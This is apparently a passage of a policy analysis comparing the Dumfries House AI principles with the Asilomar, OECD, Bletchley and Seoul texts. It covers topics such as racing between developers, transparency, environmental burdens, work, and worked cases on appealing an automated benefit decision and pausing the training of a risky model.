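The Dumfries House heading "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" repeats the main concern of the Bletchley Declaration without naming a danger or a precaution. The governments at Bletchley were particularly worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and wanted developers to test their systems. Companies at the Seoul summit then promised to set risk thresholds.

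The passage on "potential existential risks" goes further than the Bletchley Declaration, which does not mention extinction. It is closer to Asilomar's Principle 21, which requires people to plan for catastrophic and existential risks and reduce them in proportion to "their expected impact". Expected impact is the probability of a risk multiplied by the harm it would do. A 0.1% chance of an accident that kills ten million people has an expected impact of 10,000 deaths, so it deserves far more effort than an accident that is certain to kill 100.

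This calculation is hard to do because nobody can measure the probability of an event that has never happened. Two honest researchers could produce estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred. But under Principle 21, a developer may not ignore a risk merely because it is unlikely. The Dumfries House passage, as reported, requires developers to address existential risks but does not specify how much effort they should make.

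Faisal reports that the US National Security Agency publicly urged AI laboratories in the same week to pause some of their cryptography research. That request was easier to follow than a call for prudence, because two laboratories could make opposite decisions about the same research and both call themselves prudent. An outside evaluator with access to a laboratory's records could quickly check whether it had paused the research.

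### Racing between developers

None of the ten headings deals with racing between AI developers, and neither Ditchley nor the press accounts describe a practical implication about it. Asilomar had a principle on racing, which was that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. The Dumfries House text therefore omits one of the few older principles that addressed developers directly.

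The omission is surprising because several leading rivals took part in the talks, and developers had already said they could slow down only if the others did. One possible reason is competition law, which restricts agreements between rival companies to limit output, so company lawyers may have preferred a text that did not discuss the pace of development. The participants may also have disagreed about racing, or thought governments should deal with it.

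The OECD views competition more favourably. In the preamble to its Recommendation, governments want to turn trustworthiness into "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace", so that companies win customers by being trustworthy. This can work when the customer bears the risk and can judge the product. For example, a bank that might have to defend its lending decisions in court has a good reason to buy software that explains them. Competition works much less well for a model that could help someone attack a power grid, because most of the people who would lose their electricity are not the developer's customers.

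The Seoul commitments did not mention racing but reduced one cause of it. Sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks at the same time, so none had to take on the burden alone. Since each company set its own thresholds, however, a company could still gain an advantage by setting them high. A future version of the Dumfries House Principles could ask developers to agree on common thresholds, although they would probably need a government's approval to avoid the risk of breaking competition law.

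### Transparency and honesty

The Dumfries House text repeats the word "transparent" but omits most of the detail the OECD gave it. Its seventh heading applies transparency to AI in general, without specifying what people should be able to see.

Suppose a bank's chatbot advises a customer to move her savings. Under the OECD principles, the bank should tell her that she is talking to a machine. If the advice causes her a loss, she should get information that helps her dispute the advice. The bank could satisfy the Dumfries House heading in the same way, or it could point to a long technical report on its website and call the chatbot transparent by design.

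The Seoul companies promised instead to report publicly on what their models could do, where they failed and which uses were inappropriate. Such reports help a bank choose a model more than they help the bank's customer. Under the Asilomar principles, it should be possible to find out why something went wrong.

Honesty is the Dumfries House text's main addition here. The OECD and Bletchley texts both deal with false or deceptive content that people make with AI and then spread. An honest system would also avoid deceiving its own user. For example, it would not tell the bank's customer that it had checked her account when it had not. The reported protection of children and vulnerable adults from manipulation is also new, since neither the Asilomar principles nor the Seoul commitments mention children.

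### Shared benefits and the environment

The eighth Dumfries House heading covers the burdens of AI as well as its benefits. Asilomar already had two principles on sharing AI's benefits and prosperity, but the part on burdens is more original. A developer could satisfy the Asilomar principles by offering everyone a free chatbot, even if people near its data centre paid more for electricity as a result. Those higher bills count as a burden under the Dumfries House heading.

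The OECD text is more precise about who should benefit, mentioning underrepresented groups and the reduction of "economic, social, gender and other inequalities". However, it addresses this principle to all "stakeholders", a term that includes everyone whom AI affects. On paper, a cleaner who loses work to a machine therefore shares the duty to reduce inequality with the company that made the machine. The Dumfries House heading avoids this odd result only because it does not name anyone.

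The Dumfries House Principles are the strongest of the five texts on the environment. Asilomar and Seoul leave it out, and the governments at Bletchley mentioned climate and biodiversity mainly as problems that AI could help to solve. The OECD calls for outcomes that protect "natural environments" and made sustainability an explicit aim in 2024. The Dumfries House Principles state that AI "must" serve the environment as well as people, and their practical implications reportedly mention energy, water, land and local communities.

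The details in the Dumfries House text would let residents ask how much water a data centre will take from the local river in a dry summer, whereas the OECD wording would support a general objection to a polluting project. The Dumfries House text sets no limit, so a developer could answer fully and still build the data centre.

The emphasis also reflects the King's interests. LaCasse reports that the King said at the reception that he wanted society to benefit from AI while humanity, "as part of nature, remains sacred". That idea is more demanding than dividing electricity costs, but people who do not share his view of nature can still accept the practical points about water and land.

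### Work and education

The OECD covered work thoroughly in 2019. Its principles include internationally recognised labour rights, and it recommends that governments train workers and help those who lose their jobs. Asilomar covered work only in a question for researchers about how to increase prosperity through automation while "maintaining people's resources and purpose". The Dumfries House heading on fulfilling work answers part of that question by treating work as a possible source of purpose.

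On work, the most useful addition in the Dumfries House Principles is the reported protection of entry-level roles, which none of the older texts mentions. But the new principles give workers less influence. The OECD principles include internationally recognised labour rights, such as joining a union and bargaining collectively, so employees could expect a say in how their employer introduces AI. Under the Dumfries House heading, an employer could decide alone which jobs are fulfilling.

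The OECD's recommendations also address governments, which can pay for training. A dismissed call-centre worker could ask a minister what the government had done for people like them. The Dumfries House text does not specify whether the worker should ask the minister, the employer or the company that made the software.

On education, the OECD wants people to learn the skills they need to use AI and work alongside it, while the tenth Dumfries House heading is about using AI to improve education itself, especially for young and disadvantaged people. A school could do either without the other, for example by giving every pupil an AI tutor but not teaching them how AI works. The Dumfries House heading is less new than it looks, because the Bletchley governments also hoped that AI would improve education, though they mentioned it only briefly.

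### A person refused a benefit

Suppose a man applies for a disability benefit. The agency scores his claim with software and tells him by letter that he does not qualify. He wants a person to review the decision.

Of the five texts, only the Dumfries House Principles would let him ask for exactly that. Thesis9 reports a right of appeal to a human against the most serious decisions that involve AI, with health, justice, education and security as examples. Welfare is not among them, but the list is open-ended, and losing the money for food or rent is clearly serious. Faisal's stricter rule, that only a human may deny someone care, might apply if the benefit pays for a carer, but probably not if it replaces lost wages.

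The agency made the decision, so it is the obvious body to provide the appeal, although the accounts do not specify who should. The company that supplied the software could help by including a simple way to pass cases to staff. The man would know whether he had reached a person, but he would find it much harder to tell whether that person had read his medical records or just confirmed the software's score. The reported text also has no deadline for deciding appeals, so he could go a year without the money before winning his.

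The OECD principles treat the agency as an "AI actor" because it operates the system, so it should give him the information he needs to challenge the result. The qualifier "feasible and useful" does not apply to that information. The agency should also have safeguards such as human oversight.

He would therefore be better informed under the OECD principles, but he could not be sure that a human would hear his challenge. The two texts would work best together, since he would need someone to hear his appeal and would find it hard to win without knowing the reasons for the decision. If his government had adhered to the Recommendation, a journalist could also point out that one of its agencies was ignoring it. The OECD committee reviews national policies and would not take up his case.

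The other three texts would give him little or nothing. People at the agency chose to use the software, so they complied with Asilomar's principle on human control. Another Asilomar principle would let somebody find out why the system had harmed him, though that person might not be him. Asilomar's requirement for an explanation that a human can audit covers only judicial decisions, so it would help him only if he went to court and the court also used AI. The Bletchley governments recognised that fairness and human oversight needed attention, but promised nothing to people in his position. The Seoul commitments concern severe risks from frontier models, which do not include a wrong decision about one person's benefit.

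Binding law already goes further in some places. Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has given people a right to human intervention in many fully automated decisions that seriously affect them, and British law has a similar safeguard. A court can enforce this right, so a claimant in Europe should start with it.

The Dumfries House principle could still help the man, because it reportedly applies whenever AI is "involved" in a decision. If a caseworker approves the software's score with one click, the agency may argue that the decision was not fully automated and that the legal right does not apply. The man could quote the principle to ask for a proper review anyway, but he could not use it to claim compensation for the months without money. For that he would need something like the principle of "full reparation for damage", which the Victorian Law Reform Commission lists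 as part of a 2023 Brazilian bill on AI.

### A model that may exceed its developer's safety measures

Suppose a developer is halfway through training its next model. Early tests suggest that the finished model could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus, and that the company's filters would miss some requests for such help. A rival plans to release a comparable model in two months. The managers have to decide whether to continue training.

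The Seoul commitments give companies the clearest instructions. A company would have to stop if no safeguard could keep the risk below its own threshold. The commitments contain no exception for a company whose rival is about to release a similar model.

The company itself would judge whether it had kept this promise, and the public would not normally see the test results. Where appropriate, however, the company should give "trusted actors", including its home government, the details too risky to publish. An official at a national safety institute might therefore learn of the problem long before the public did.

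Under the Dumfries House Principles, the managers should be prudent, which could mean either stopping the training now or finishing the model and keeping it off the market until the filters work. The reported duty to address unintended consequences doesn't clearly settle which, because the danger is deliberate misuse. George Osborne's statement that safety should set the pace of progress would support stopping, but it was a comment on the principles, not one of them.

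No outsider could tell whether the managers had followed the Dumfries House text, because they would not have to tell anyone about the tests or record the reasons for their decision. Even if a journalist obtained the minutes, the company could say that its managers had discussed the danger at length and had therefore been prudent.

Of the five texts, only Asilomar deals with the rival. Under Principle 5, the two companies should cooperate so that neither cuts corners, which might mean a call between their heads of safety to agree that both will wait. Principle 21 would also require precautions in proportion to the expected harm, which is very large for an artificial epidemic. But the principles do not cover what the managers should do if the rival refuses to wait, and outsiders would probably not hear about the call.

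The OECD's safety principle applies throughout a system's life, which the OECD defines to include building the model. The managers therefore could not wait until release to ask whether the system posed an "unreasonable" risk under foreseeable misuse. That question is useful, but the managers would answer it themselves. The OECD principles also call for records of how a system was developed, which could help an inquiry after a disaster.

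The Bletchley Declaration gives developers a strong responsibility to test such models, and this company has done so. The declaration also encourages the company to be open about its plans to monitor and reduce the danger, but it doesn't specify what should follow from a bad result. A company could publish its plans, continue training and reasonably claim to have followed the declaration.

Someone inside the company would probably be the first to know that the managers had ignored a warning. California's SB 53 protects certain employees of large developers when they report catastrophic risks to the authorities. An engineer who reported this decision could compare the test results with the published threshold to show that the company had broken its Seoul promise, but to show that it had broken the Dumfries House Principles, the engineer would first have to persuade people that continuing was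 imprudent.
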